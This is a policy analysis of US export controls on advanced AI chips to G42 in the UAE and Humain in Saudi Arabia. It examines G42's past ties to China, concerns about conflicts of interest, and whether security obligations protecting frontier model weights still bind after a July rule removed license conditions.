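David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, defended the Gulf deals in May 2025 as good for American technology. He thought a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily stop anyone from diverting chips to China. He argued that AI hardware is large and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", The National reported.

Inspectors can largely account for chips by counting server racks, and thousands of racks are hard to hide. But a portable drive holding a frontier model's weights would easily fit in a briefcase.

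Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and seven other Democratic senators wrote to the administration that month. They called the UAE and Saudi Arabia important partners but asked for safeguards to protect human rights and keep American technology from reaching Russia and China. Like Sacks, they were mainly concerned about technology moving on to another country.

Many of the doubts about G42 concern its past. Axios reported that a House committee had found "extensive ties" between G42 and Chinese companies involved in surveillance and military research. G42 told CSIS that it had sold its shares in ByteDance and two other Chinese companies in 2023, and had scrapped Chinese hardware that cost $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. This is fairly good evidence that G42 changed its suppliers, although a G42 representative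 admitted that much of the hardware had already lost value.

The CSIS paper still gives other reasons for skepticism. G42's Chinese investments had moved to another company that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. China also raised no public objection, which the paper describes as peculiar because China has retaliated against other countries for removing its equipment. As of 2021, the state telecommunications company e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, which builds the data centers. In 2024, e& agreed to work with Huawei on making e&'s own networks and data centers more energy-efficient.

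DarkMatter may be more relevant to the risk of theft by the host. This Emirati company took part in years of covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists. It dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. The CSIS paper includes this in the case against trusting G42. If G42 did absorb parts of DarkMatter, the company guarding American models may employ people who have broken into systems for the Emirati state.

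Other critics question why Washington relaxed its terms. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million, according to EnterpriseAM. MGX used that business's digital currency for a $2 billion investment. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that these deals and later favors to the UAE raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the July rule after it came out. The critics haven't proved that the investment bought the rule, but their suspicion makes it harder to take the government's approval as evidence that G42's security is good.

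### What happens to the terms without a license

The strongest criticism of the July rule is that it removed the legal basis for G42's obligations. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that G42 can now buy chips and host frontier models without the security conditions the Commerce Department had imposed on earlier shipments. It predicts that weights will become harder to protect and finds no new security commitments from the UAE in return.

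Al Kaissi called the idea that G42 would relax its security "inaccurate" and said the company would continue to implement the RTE, The National reported. He may well mean it, but his promise is weaker than a license condition. Breaking a license condition can be a crime under US export law, while abandoning a voluntary program usually breaks no law.

The old conditions probably no longer apply even to the chips G42 already had. Under section 750.7(i) of the export rules, exporters and recipients are generally free of a license's conditions once the same items can be exported to the recipient without a license. Microsoft is also on the approved list, so its conditions have probably lapsed too.

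Some obligations remain. Microsoft can still enforce its agreement with G42, at least for its own technology, but another developer would need a similar contract. BIS can still act against prohibited users and uses, and its November 2026 rule again requires a license if a data center provides a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. This requirement closes part of the gap Just Security described in July, but it doesn't address theft by an employee or the host state.

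G42 has commercial reasons both to keep its security promises and to abandon them. One of its executives told CSIS in 2024 that the cost of compliance was too high and was driving customers to less strict competitors, so G42 has a reason to cut back once nobody requires the controls. But it also wants BIS to extend its status in April 2027, and a theft or a public dispute with Microsoft before then would be very damaging. Its promises are therefore probably most reliable until that deadline.

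The extension is also a good opportunity for BIS to restore binding terms. It could make G42's status depend on an outside audit, American control of the logs, limits on outgoing data and a ban on loading frontier weights into rooms that G42's staff can enter alone. If BIS instead lets the status expire, G42 will need licenses for new chips, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi will keep working. BIS would therefore have to write the new licenses to cover the whole site.

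### Humain's license in Saudi Arabia

Humain received approval for the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025, with security and reporting requirements described in the same general terms. It had at least some of the chips by December, according to Just Security. But the July rule didn't cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still depends on a license that the US government can revoke for a particular product or user.

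The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that this makes Humain's access less secure than G42's. She said it was unclear whether BIS has an arrangement in Saudi Arabia like its export control officer in the UAE. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023.

Humain's security requirements are still legally binding, while G42's are now largely voluntary. On paper, this gives the United States more control over Humain, which helps protect weights, even though it trusts Humain less than G42. It is unknown whether Humain's requirements mention weights. A developer that wants to run a model on Humain's servers would have to ask Humain to disclose the terms, because US law generally prevents BIS from doing so.
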